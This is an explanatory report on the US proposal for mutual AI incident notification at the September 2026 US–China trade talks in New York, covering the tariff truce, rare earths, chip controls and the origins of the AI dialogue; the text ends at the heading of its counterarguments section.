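# The US proposal for AI incident notification at the US–China trade talks in New York, September 2026

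## The trade negotiations before September 2026

At trade talks in New York on 20 September 2026, the United States proposed to China that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. An AI incident is generally an event in which an artificial intelligence system causes or threatens harm. President Donald Trump was to receive China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington four days later. The officials at the talks had by then spent sixteen months bargaining over tariffs, minerals and soybeans.

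### The negotiators

Scott Bessent is the US Treasury secretary. Jamieson Greer is the US trade representative, who negotiates trade agreements and whose office (USTR) investigates other countries' trade practices. Their counterpart, He Lifeng, is a vice premier and a member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's inner leadership. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) gives both titles when it announces delegations he leads. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) also calls him the "lead person for China-U.S. economic and trade affairs". Yicai's *中美经贸磋商在美国纽约举行* (2026), a short notice on the New York talks, gives Bessent and Greer the same title for the American side.

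All three hold this role under a joint statement the two governments issued in Geneva in May 2025. The passage, which the law firm Fredrikson reproduces, provides for "a mechanism to continue discussions about economic and trade relations" and names He, Bessent and Greer as representatives. The New York talks were part of the series held under this consultation mechanism.

None of the three can bind a government alone. After the October 2025 round in Kuala Lumpur, according to Geopolitechs' *After US China Malaysia trade talks*, the negotiators had an initial consensus that still needed internal approval on each side, and Trump and Xi kept the final decisions for themselves. Several agencies then have to carry out a deal, and Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, shows how they divide the work. Greer's office handles port fees and exemptions from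 certain tariffs, while the Commerce Department handles export controls. In China, a tariff commission under the State Council (the cabinet), the Ministry of Transport and MOFCOM each handle some of the measures. Bessent's Treasury runs none of these measures, so another department would have to act on any promise he made about, say, chip exports.

### Eight rounds of talks

In early 2025 Trump imposed two new tariffs (taxes on imports, paid by the importer) on Chinese goods under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which gives the president economic powers in a declared emergency. The first, meant to press China over the chemicals used to make fentanyl, reached 20%. The second, the "reciprocal" tariff, started at 34% in April and rose as the two governments retaliated against each other. The Washington Times (2025) reported from Geneva that Bessent called the resulting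 rates "the equivalent of an embargo".

There the two sides cancelled 91 percentage points of tariffs on each other's goods and suspended another 24 points for 90 days, a reduction of 115 points in all. The US kept 10 points of its reciprocal tariff, which together with its 20% fentanyl tariff made 30%. The suspended 24 points then became a regular subject of the talks. In Stockholm in July, the negotiators agreed to keep them suspended for 90 more days, as MOFCOM (2025) announced. The White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025) gives the dates of that round and the earlier London round.

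China counts the New York talks as the eighth round. Xinhua's *Eighth round of China-U.S. economic and trade consultations yields positive consensus* (2026) dates them 20 to 23 September, with a continuation in Washington. The number is correct if the count starts at Geneva, which makes Madrid the fourth round (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *US and China resume talks on tariffs and TikTok*, 2025) and Kuala Lumpur the fifth (Wang, *Outcomes of fifth round of trade talks*, China Daily, 2025). In February 2026 MOFCOM (2026) referred to the next round as the sixth, and it took place in Paris in March. The result was modest, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach preliminary consensus on some issues* (2026). The seventh round took place in South Korea on 13 May, the day before the Beijing summit, according to MOFCOM's account of the summit's trade results.

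The count depends on whether it includes Geneva, where the governments agreed to create the mechanism. A photo caption in China Daily (2025) describes London as the mechanism's first meeting, which would make New York the seventh. Neither count includes video calls between the three officials.

| Round | Place | Date | Main result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Geneva | May 2025 | Tariffs down 115 points on each side | The Washington Times |
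| 2 | London | 9–10 June 2025 | First meeting under the new mechanism | China Daily |
| 3 | Stockholm | 28–29 July 2025 | 24 points suspended for 90 more days | MOFCOM |
| 4 | Madrid | From 14 September 2025 | Talks on tariffs and the video app TikTok | Hawaii Tribune-Herald |
| 5 | Kuala Lumpur | 25–26 October 2025 | The trade truce | Wang |
| 6 | Paris | 15–16 March 2026 | Preliminary consensus on some issues | Xinhua |
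| 7 | Seoul | 13 May 2026 | Groundwork for the Beijing summit | MOFCOM |
| 8 | New York and Washington | 20–23 September 2026 | Trade results for the Washington summit; first AI dialogue | Xinhua |

### The trade truce

By the autumn of 2025 the dispute had moved from tariffs to export controls, which require a government licence to sell certain goods abroad. On 29 September the United States announced the Affiliates Rule. Exporters already needed a licence to sell controlled goods to foreign organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List, and the new rule extended those restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. On 9 October China widened its own controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. It also added certain industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare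 earth controls until January* (2026). China faced a further American tariff of 100% when the negotiators met in Kuala Lumpur. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, a few days later, so some writers name the truce after Busan.

The 2025 trade deal consists mostly of one-year suspensions. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the American terms. The United States cut the fentanyl tariff by 10 percentage points, kept 24 points of the reciprocal tariff suspended until 10 November 2026, and suspended both the Affiliates Rule and a set of port fees aimed at Chinese shipping. China suspended its October export controls, its matching tariffs and its own port fees. By the American account, it also agreed to buy 12 million tonnes of US soybeans in the last two months of 2025 and at least 25 million tonnes in each of the next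 three years. China bought 22 million tonnes in 2024, according to Chinese state media figures in Transport Topics' *US-China Deal Is Undoing Damage From Trade War*.

The two governments published different accounts of the deal on rare earths. The White House wrote that China would issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, which meant the "de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". MOFCOM's list of outcomes contains no such promise. Under it, China will suspend the measures of 9 October for one year and "study and refine specific plans". The White House's description covers an earlier set of rare earth controls, from April 2025, but MOFCOM's suspension does not, and *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*, by lawyers at Morrison Foerster, called the status of those controls ambiguous. Much of the later dispute over mineral supplies stems from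 this difference between the two texts.

If the truce had simply lapsed on 10 November 2026, the Affiliates Rule and the American port fees would have come back, and 178 exemptions from older US tariffs on Chinese goods would have ended. On the Chinese side, Ma's inventory includes a 24% additional tariff on American goods, port fees on US-linked ships, export controls on 16 American organisations and restrictions on 11 more from China's "unreliable entity list", a trade blacklist. The October rare earth controls would have returned as well. A Chinese ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States had a slightly later date, 27 November, according to China Briefing's *US and China Reach Trade Concessions Following Trump-Xi Meeting* (2025). (In September 2026 the governments agreed to move the November deadline to 10 January 2027.)

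This inventory omits the 24 American points because the US Supreme Court struck down the IEEPA tariffs, both suspended and active, in February 2026. Until then, Chinese goods had faced a 20% tariff under that law. The administration then put a 10% surcharge on all trading partners under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which generally limits such measures to 150 days. When the surcharge expired on 24 July, the administration turned to Section 301 of the same act, which allows duties after an investigation into foreign trade practices, as Morgan Lewis' *US Administration Rebuilds Global Tariff Program Under Section 301* (2026) describes. The new duties cover 60 economies, including China, at rates of 10 to 12.5%, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Trump Administration Imposes New Section 301 Tariffs on 60 Trading Partners* (2026). BorderBuddy's guide for importers, *Section 122 Is Out. Section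 301 Is In* (2026), lists China's rate as 12.5%.

By the summer of 2026, the truce no longer limited the US tariff that had been its main subject. The main US measures it still held back were the Affiliates Rule and the port fees. The ceiling on tariffs had become an informal understanding. In May, Zhang (2026) reported in *China, US Make Progress on Tariffs, Agricultural Trade, Other Key Issues* that MOFCOM hoped US tariffs would not exceed the Kuala Lumpur level "regardless of the reason". Bessent expected China to accept restored tariffs if they stayed within that level. The new duty of 12.5% was below the old 20%, which left the administration some room to raise it.

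### Rare earths and chips

Each government controls something that the other's industry cannot easily replace. China dominates the supply or processing of critical minerals, including rare earths, that manufacturers need. Processing matters more here than mining because a country with its own ore still needs plants to refine it. In April 2025 China started to require permits for exports of several rare earths, which gave it leverage because a delayed permit can hold up a factory abroad. The White House's fact sheet on the May summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. It also criticizes Chinese limits on the sale of rare earth processing equipment, which make it harder for anyone else to build a rival supply.

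The US counterpart to China's control over minerals is its control over advanced chips. Companies train and run AI models on these chips. The leading designs come from American firms such as Nvidia, and US export controls determine which ones Chinese customers may buy. Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) describes Trump seeking to limit China's access to advanced chips and Xi threatening to withhold minerals needed for computers and weapons.

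The negotiations have dealt more directly with China's mineral controls than with American chip controls, though. China suspended its October mineral controls as part of the truce. The American terms affected chips only indirectly, through the Affiliates Rule, and left the controls on advanced chips unchanged. According to *The Xi-Trump Summit* (Huld 2026), Greer confirmed that the two sides did not discuss chip export controls at the May summit, although Nvidia's chief executive had come along. The United States had approved one of Nvidia's AI chips, the H200, for sale to China in January, but in May the sale was still waiting for import requirements from the Chinese government.

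### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Trump met Xi in Beijing on 14 and 15 May. The main trade result was a Board of Trade, a joint body to manage trade in "non-sensitive" goods. Greer had first raised the idea in March. As Reuters' *Trump, Xi to weigh tariff cuts on $30 billion of imports* (2026) pointed out, the United States was no longer demanding that China give up its state-directed economic model, and was instead looking for goods that the two countries could trade without raising national security concerns. Bessent's examples, quoted in Evenett's *The Missing Deliverable* (2026), were fireworks and very low-end consumer products, which the United States has no intention of making at home again.

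Each side would lower tariffs on about $30 billion of the other's goods. MOFCOM described this as an agreement "in principle" to cuts of equivalent scale, and left the structure of the board for later talks. The choice of goods was also undecided, and on 2 June USTR (2026) asked the American public for suggestions by 10 July, with replies due by 27 July. The other new body, a Board of Investment, would be a forum for investment questions. Neither government's published list of the summit's trade results includes AI.

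When asked what the United States had gained beyond sales of aircraft and farm goods, US Trade Representative Greer said, "I get to keep tariffs on China, which is pretty awesome," Shepardson and Lawder reported for Reuters.

Both governments confirmed the sale of 200 Boeing aircraft, but only the White House put a figure on the farm sales, at least $17 billion a year through 2028 on top of the soybeans. That is about twice the value of all US farm exports to China in 2025, which had fallen 65.7% to $8.4 billion, according to Reuters' *China to buy at least $17 billion in US agricultural products annually* (2026). When a reporter asked about progress on 2 July, MOFCOM (2026) spoke of a "guiding target" for two-way farm trade, which is much weaker than a commitment to buy. The two governments also described the rare earth terms differently, as they had after Kuala Lumpur. In its fact sheet,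 the US said China would address the shortages, while MOFCOM said it would review licence applications for compliant civilian uses in accordance with the law.

The leaders did not extend the truce. Bessent told Reuters on 19 May that the United States was "not in a rush", and MOFCOM replied the next day that an extension was in both countries' interest.

### The complaints of July

On 30 July the three negotiators held a video call of more than an hour to prepare for Xi's visit. Bessent told Axios afterwards that the United States expected China "to fully meet its commitments on rare earths and U.S. agricultural products", the two subjects on which the governments had never published the same terms. A source familiar with the talks said that over several months China had adopted measures that created risks for American firms and were meant to deter lawful US national security actions, and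 that it had kept escalating after repeated complaints.

In the call, China expressed "serious concern" over recent American restrictions, according to Xinhua. CP24's *China tells US of serious concern over latest trade restrictions* (2026) reported that the United States had just banned imports of humanoid and four-legged robots, and that the day before the call China had accused it of trying to "suppress" Chinese companies. Both sides still agreed to keep using the consultation mechanism. Xi's visit was set for 24 September, less than seven weeks before the truce was due to expire.

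## How AI came onto the trade agenda

American and Chinese officials had discussed the risks of AI through diplomatic channels, but those talks stopped before 2026. Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Beijing in May 2026. By September, responsibility for it had passed to Bessent, who was already in charge of the trade talks.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed on the need for one. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, and China sent people from five ministries and agencies and from a Communist Party foreign affairs office (Watson, 2024, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks*).

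The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegates protested against American "restrictions and pressure" on their country's AI (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). The meeting produced no joint statement or common project. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, blames this on a mismatch between the delegations: the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) criticizes the American side more. It describes the Geneva channel as the work of generalists from the diplomatic and security staffs, and gives this as the main reason the channel did not survive the change of president.

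When they met in Lima that November, Biden and Xi did agree that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In June 2026 Asia Society still counted this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The agreement is a statement of principle, with no procedure for exchanging information. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that after Trump returned to office, Washington showed little interest in resuming talks on AI safety, and that the two governments argued mostly about chips.

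### AI at the May summit

Interest returned in the spring of 2026, partly because of Mythos, a system built by the American AI company Anthropic. Mythos was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and banks and other companies were making urgent repairs. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that government officials feared criminals or terrorists would use Mythos to disrupt markets and the global financial system. Unnamed administration officials had also told Reuters before the summit that the two countries needed a regular way to talk about AI, to avoid an accidental conflict. A Fudan University analysis that quotes them adds that China's Foreign Ministry would not confirm any plan for a dialogue.

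On 14 May, the first day of the summit, CNBC aired an interview in which Bessent announced that the "two A.I. superpowers" would start talking. He said they would set up a protocol on best practices to "make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". He argued that China was interested because it was behind, and he doubted that the two countries would be having this discussion if China were ahead. The United States, he said, would put its own best practices and values into the arrangement and then "roll those out to the world".

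Trump was less definite. When Fox News asked whether the two countries might agree on guardrails, he confirmed that he and Xi had talked about it and answered, "That could be." He then said that guardrails were hard to propose while the countries were competing, but that he wanted some anyway. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* concludes from his other remarks that the leaders had discussed very little about AI beyond working together on safety standards.

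Beijing formally announced the dialogue on 19 May, when Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that the presidents had held "constructive exchanges on AI" and had agreed to launch a dialogue between the two governments (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*, 2026). Washington issued no matching statement, so the public American commitment to the dialogue rested largely on Bessent's interviews. According to AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, he had ranked the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment.

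Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks. China never confirmed that timetable, and the talks were delayed. In mid-July, about when the eight weeks ran out, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) still called the dialogue "proposed".

Beijing had not published an agenda either. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, pointed out that this left the United States to shape many of the proposed topics. Chinese scholars had offered some ideas, which AI Safety China collected. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. She thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and suggested narrower steps, including a way to communicate about AI incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed that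 the two countries report safety incidents to each other, provided that China not be "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. Neither scholar spoke for the government, but the idea of reporting incidents was circulating in China four months before Bessent raised it in New York.

### Why the Treasury took the lead

A finance ministry is an unusual place to handle AI safety. The simplest explanation is that Bessent was already dealing with his Chinese counterpart. Trump had put him in charge of the trade negotiations, and the AI dialogue grew out of those, according to Asia Society. *Scoop: U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quotes a senior administration official who gave much the same reason, calling Bessent and Greer "the point guys on China".

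Bessent also had his own reasons to follow AI. If attackers used a model like Mythos against banks, the damage would fall within the Treasury's remit, and by May the department was working with the 11 largest American banks to fix their software. Bessent had helped calm a dispute between Anthropic and the administration that began at the Pentagon. In June he was one of the few cabinet members beside Trump at a G7 press conference on an American-led effort to coordinate global AI standards. He shared the role with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who led the AI discussions at a G20 meeting in North Carolina in early September.

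The Treasury, however, knows little about testing AI models. Asia Society describes Bessent's staff as small and says most of the government's expertise is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of Lutnick's department. The leading American developers voluntarily let CAISI evaluate their models, but it cannot block a release. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a classified setting since April 2024. Bessent would need experts from agencies like these to tell him how serious a given failure was. China has a similar problem, since several ministries and regulators share responsibility for AI and none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models.

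Putting AI in the trade talks also made it easier to exchange concessions on AI for concessions on other subjects. The Carnegie Endowment warned against a "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would loosen its chip controls in return for Chinese promises on AI safety. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted to keep export controls out of the dialogue and limit it to exchanging technical practices. Chip exports were outside Bessent's authority. When CNBC asked him about reported approvals to sell H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies, he said he had no knowledge of them. But the same negotiators were handling tariffs, minerals and AI in the same meetings, and Trump could combine the subjects if he wished.

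### Bessent's statement of 16 September

Four days before the New York talks, Bessent wrote in a statement to Axios that the United States remained the leader in AI and was open to discussions on "avoiding shared risks and avoiding bifurcation of our two systems". He expected them to cover "both open and closed weight models".

Bessent did not list the shared risks. His remarks in May suggest that he mainly meant criminals, terrorists or other non-state groups obtaining powerful models, which would threaten both countries. This was a change of emphasis from June, when he named China itself as the main danger, according to *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026). The two positions are compatible, because a government can try to stay ahead of a rival and still want to keep dangerous tools from third parties, but they limit how much each side will tell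 the other.

Incident notification is difficult in cybersecurity because both countries fear AI-assisted hacking by third parties but also hack each other. CSIS notes that in November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a largely autonomous, AI-enabled espionage campaign by actors affiliated with China, which targeted 30 organisations and got into several. The United States saw this as an AI incident, but if the Chinese government was involved, it would have had no reason to report it. Asia Society suggests that nuclear and biological misuse might be an easier place to start, since neither government wants such capabilities to spread.

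The Chinese news site Guancha translated the phrase about "bifurcation" as preventing the two systems from "moving towards a split". Bessent did not explain which systems he meant. He was most likely referring to American and Chinese AI developing separately, each with its own models, chips, and technical and safety standards. A test result from one country would then mean little in the other, and officials would find it harder to agree on what had gone wrong in an incident. The American-led standards effort that Trump and Bessent had promoted at the G7, a group that does not include China, could produce such a split if China kept to its own rules.

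Tsinghua CISS observed that Washington wanted to discuss shared risks while it expanded sanctions and export controls against Chinese AI. Those measures push Chinese companies to build a separate supply of chips. Another issue was whose standards would prevail. In May, Bessent had spoken of spreading American practices to the world, which is close to what Cai said China would refuse.

The last part of the statement, on open weights, was the most specific. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and whoever has them can run it. A company with a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own servers and can cut off a user who misuses the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A plan to keep powerful models from non-state groups would therefore be incomplete if it did not cover open-weight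 models, which are a speciality of Chinese developers. MacCarthy and Schonander had advised leaving open-source policy out of the dialogue, and Cai had warned against using security as a reason to restrict it. Bessent included open weights, choosing a broader and more contentious agenda than they had recommended.

### The dispute over slowing down

The statement came during a public argument about the pace of AI. On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Trump rejected the idea, saying that a slowdown would help China catch up with American companies (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*). Curi and Caputo wrote that the administration flatly refused. Bessent's offer to talk about risks was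 consistent with that refusal, because he had not proposed limiting what American companies could build.

China did not endorse a slowdown either. On 14 September Guo warned that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese version includes a part of the question that the English report omits, in which the reporter also cited Amodei as saying that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American national security. Guo's words in Chinese were closer to "spreading all kinds of threat narratives" than to "fear-mongering". He may have been objecting to talk of a Chinese threat as much as to talk of dangerous AI, although the Chinese headline refers to "AI threat narratives".

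Guo's answer the next day supports that reading. When a reporter asked how China assessed the risks, he said that the speed of AI development made it more important to strengthen safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control". He pointed to version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the authorities had released the day before. It updates the official classification of AI risks. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) also reports his view that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for global AI governance. Xi had made a similar case for an international system in a July speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

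China had agreed to the bilateral dialogue in May, when Guo called the two countries the "leading AI powers" that needed to work together. China evidently considered this compatible with wanting the rules made at the UN, although a private arrangement with the United States is in some tension with that position.

The US-China Business Council represents about 270 American companies with business in China. In a statement that week, it asked the two governments to create formal channels to discuss AI safety, consult each other on AI policy and "manage significant AI incidents", and to align their technical and evaluation standards. China Daily's *Beijing, Washington hold candid exchanges during talks on economic and trade issues* (2026) reports that the council also opposed measures that unnecessarily restricted access to markets and supply chains. Its members have an obvious commercial interest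 in that access. The council's request about incidents came within days of Bessent's proposal for a notification mechanism, but there is no public evidence that he took the idea from it.

### What the governments had announced by 19 September

Little of this was on the official agenda. On 19 September MOFCOM announced that He would lead a delegation to the United States from that day until 23 September to discuss "economic and trade issues of mutual concern". China Daily's *Trade talks raise expectations of US business community* (2026) reports no mention of AI in the notice. Bessent had said on the record that he was open to discussing AI risks and expected both kinds of model to come up, but he had not mentioned incident notification.

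The other details came from unnamed sources, who told Curi and Caputo to expect several hours of meetings on AI, trade, rare earths and other economic issues, with a flexible agenda and perhaps lower-level talks on Monday. In their Reuters preview, *US Treasury's Bessent, China's He to launch talks on AI, trade* (2026), Lawder and Slodkowski went further, describing the negotiators as trying to prepare potential agreements on AI, tariffs and critical minerals for the summit. Neither government had publicly promised an agreement on AI, and Curi and Caputo thought a major breakthrough on safety unlikely.

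## The meeting of 20 September and the place of AI in it

Bessent and Vice Premier He met on Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in Manhattan. The talks were due to start at 10.30 a.m. They lasted about eight hours, according to *中美经贸磋商，为元首会晤“暖场”* (2026), a commentary from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV, so they probably ended around 6.30 p.m. Reports that give the 21st use the date in Beijing, where it was already Monday when Xinhua published its readout.

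### The venue and the participants

The US and China met at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York because the UN General Assembly was about to begin, and its security measures would soon close much of midtown Manhattan. They had held the March round in Paris at the headquarters of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. A person familiar with the planning said that JPMorgan had agreed to lend its building but had no part in the meeting, according to AsiaOne's *US Treasury's Bessent, China's He to meet on Sunday at JPMorgan headquarters* (2026).

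JPMorgan had some connection to the subject, though this gave it no role in the talks. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had spoken at a G20 finance meeting in North Carolina at Bessent's invitation, and was on the guest list for Xi's state dinner. As the largest American bank, JPMorgan was presumably among the 11 banks that the Treasury had been helping to secure their software against attackers using AI.

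*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) names four participants: Bessent, Greer, Vice Premier He and Li Chenggang, a Chinese trade negotiator. All four are economic or trade officials. Working-level teams continued the meetings on Monday.

Bessent told reporters on his way in that he expected "focused, fulsome and constructive talks". Late that day, he and Greer described the results in the bank's lobby. Bessent called the day a "very successful engagement with the Chinese on trade and AI" (Mueller, 2026, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*). Li said the talks had been "not bad" and confirmed that they had covered AI. Most of the public detail about Sunday's results comes from the two Americans, and China's account was much shorter.

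### The trade agenda

The Board of Trade was the only trade subject on which the negotiators announced progress. Trump and Xi had discussed it in May but left its structure to be decided later. *Bessent proposes US-China AI safety notifications in talks with Chinese vice premier* (Lawder and Slodkowski, 2026) reports that Sunday's meeting covered plans to put the board into operation. Bessent and Greer told reporters that the two sides had agreed to do so.

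The board had not yet chosen any goods, however. Greer said that the two countries were still discussing which "nonsensitive" items could have lower tariffs, and that the list might include:

- consumer goods
- agricultural goods
- energy products
- medical devices

Stanciuc adds that the negotiators disclosed no tariff rates or product lists. Greer called the board operational, apparently meaning that it could start work, but importers in either country still had no lower tariff to plan for.

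Greer's list probably reflects what each country hopes to sell. Farm goods and energy are American exports, and both were on the American list. Consumer goods are more likely to come from China, and Bessent's examples in May were fireworks and other cheap products. Medical devices are the least obvious entry, because some are advanced electronics that a government could easily decide are sensitive.

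The more urgent subject was the trade truce, which had about seven weeks left. The Straits Times' *US Treasury’s Bessent and China’s He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) lists a possible extension among the matters both sides wanted to settle. It also quotes Kurt Campbell, a former US deputy secretary of state who chairs the consultancy The Asia Group, as saying that a truce through the end of the year was one of the few things anyone could hope for in the short term. Lü Ningsi, the Phoenix TV commentator, also counted an extension among the main purposes of the round. Bessent and Greer did not announce one on Sunday.

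American officials also wanted to secure the supply of rare earth magnets and critical minerals. Lü described these supplies as a focus of the talks but saw no breakthrough on rare earth quotas. The two governments' positions had therefore probably not changed since July, when Bessent complained that China was not fully meeting its commitments. Extending the truce would address only part of this complaint, because the truce suspends China's October 2025 controls, while the status of its earlier controls was in dispute.

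The other half of Bessent's July complaint was about farm purchases. The Straits Times expected the negotiators to examine whether China had bought what it promised, and Lü reported no breakthrough on purchase amounts. The subject may have come up indirectly through the Board of Trade. A lower Chinese tariff on American crops would make them cheaper for Chinese importers but would not oblige anyone to buy them.

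It is unclear whether the negotiators discussed Iran. The United States had been at war with Iran for more than six months, and China buys much of Iran's oil. Before the meeting, The Straits Times named American economic pressure on Iran as another issue between the two sides. Bessent might have raised it, since his department enforces US financial sanctions. But he and Greer reported nothing about it in the lobby, and Lü wrote only of "other potential topics" involving supply chain security and geopolitics. There is no public sign of an agreement on Iran.

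Greer said the meeting would lay the groundwork for a successful summit, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Xi was due in Washington on Wednesday, so the working teams had about two days to settle whatever their superiors had left open. Campbell expected Trump to announce two further meetings with Xi, probably at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen in November and the G20 summit in Miami in December.

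### How AI fitted into the day

The same negotiators handled AI, soybeans and tariffs on the same day and in the same building. In the American previews, AI was more than an addition to the trade agenda. The person who described the plans to AsiaOne put "AI security" ahead of trade, and Curi and Caputo had called the weekend's meetings "AI talks". China's announcement of He's trip mentioned only economic and trade issues. How the negotiators divided the eight hours is not public, so the order in these previews is weak evidence of how much attention AI received.

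Two months earlier, officials had been planning something more like a separate dialogue. Quartz (2026) reported in July that the two governments expected to hold AI talks before Xi's visit but had not decided who would attend, where they would meet or what they would discuss. One source said that China would spend the next month consulting internally about which ministries should send officials, and that it wanted technical rather than political talks on AI. The New York meeting, however, was political and was led by a vice premier and a Treasury secretary. Perhaps the technical dialogue was not ready in time, or both sides wanted senior officials to open it.

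It is also unclear whether the New York meeting was the AI dialogue or a discussion about starting one. Mueller reports that the officials talked about setting up a formal dialogue on AI, which implies that it did not yet exist. Lü wrote that the two sides had formally held a dialogue on AI for the first time. That can only mean the first in this series of trade talks, or the first under Trump, because the Biden administration held one in Geneva in 2024. Both accounts could be accurate if the officials discussed AI risks first and then how to continue that discussion.

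Bessent told reporters that the two sides had agreed to meet again but gave no further details, according to The Korea Times. Stanciuc reports that they agreed to meet again about AI, without setting a date, place or format. George Chen, a partner at The Asia Group, told Sedensky that the decision to continue was significant. Chen also called the notification mechanism an "initial outcome" of the talks, which was premature because on Sunday it was still an American proposal and China had not said whether it accepted.

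### Chip export controls

According to Stanciuc, Greer said that the AI discussion excluded export controls on AI chips and on the equipment used to make semiconductors. Lü similarly reports that the American side made clear that these controls were not on the agenda of the notification mechanism.

Lü and Stanciuc both paraphrase Greer's remark about chips, and neither says where he made it. Sedensky, who reported from the lobby, quotes Greer on the Board of Trade but reports nothing from him on chips. The scope of the exclusion is therefore uncertain. In Lü's version it applies only to the proposed mechanism, while in Stanciuc's it could apply to everything the two sides said about AI. Neither version establishes that the negotiators avoided chips when they discussed trade.

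Greer made a similar statement on the record about an earlier meeting, the Beijing summit in May. He told Bloomberg TV afterwards, "We did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting." CSIS found the leaders' near silence on chips surprising because observers had expected technology to be a top priority at the summit. A reader who sees the May quotation in a report on the September talks could easily mistake it for the missing original.

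The events of May also show how little such a statement rules out, since the two governments were dealing with chips at the time even if their presidents did not negotiate over them. In the days before the summit, MOFCOM had publicly attacked the MATCH Act, a US bill to tighten controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Reuters then reported that the administration had cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to several Chinese companies, according to The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing*. Greer said it was now up to China whether the purchases went ahead, as Bloomberg Government's *Greer* (2026) reports.

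The trade discussion in New York very likely touched on export controls. One of the main American concessions in the truce was the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, which is an export control, so a full extension of the truce would have to extend that suspension too. Stanciuc says chip controls are what Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen, and in July the Chinese side used its call with Bessent and Greer to complain about new American restrictions. It would be surprising if He and Li had not raised chip controls in eight hours of talks, but no official on either side has confirmed that they did.

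Excluding chips from the agenda was useful to the American side. The two sides could discuss incidents without first settling the dispute that had divided them in Geneva in 2024, and China could not openly ask for chips in return for its cooperation. But the agenda did not bind the officials. The same four were also discussing other subjects on which each side wanted something, and either side could make its cooperation on AI depend on getting it.

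### The case for using the trade talks

The most obvious advantage of the trade talks is their access to top leaders. A government that is told of a serious AI incident may have to decide within hours whether the other side is telling the truth, and that decision is likely to reach the president. Vice Premier He belongs to the Politburo, and Bessent and Greer deal with Trump directly. The talks involve more senior people than the 2024 channel did, but they may not be more durable. The joint statement that created the consultation mechanism names its representatives individually, and a successor to Bessent might be less interested in AI.

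The trade talks also had a schedule. The negotiators had to meet before the summit and before the truce expired, and the two further meetings that Campbell expected between Trump and Xi would give them more deadlines. The AI dialogue had no meeting to attach it to, so it had missed Bessent's timetable and been delayed through the summer. The consultation mechanism had also worked under severe strain in October 2025, when the negotiators agreed on the truce at the height of the dispute over rare earths.

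Lü thought regular channels of communication on trade and new technology could steady expectations and reduce the risk of misjudgement, especially in AI, and compared the proposed notifications to a hotline. Chen thought other countries might follow the precedent. Both wrote within a day or so of the meeting, before China had said whether it accepted the proposal.

### The case against

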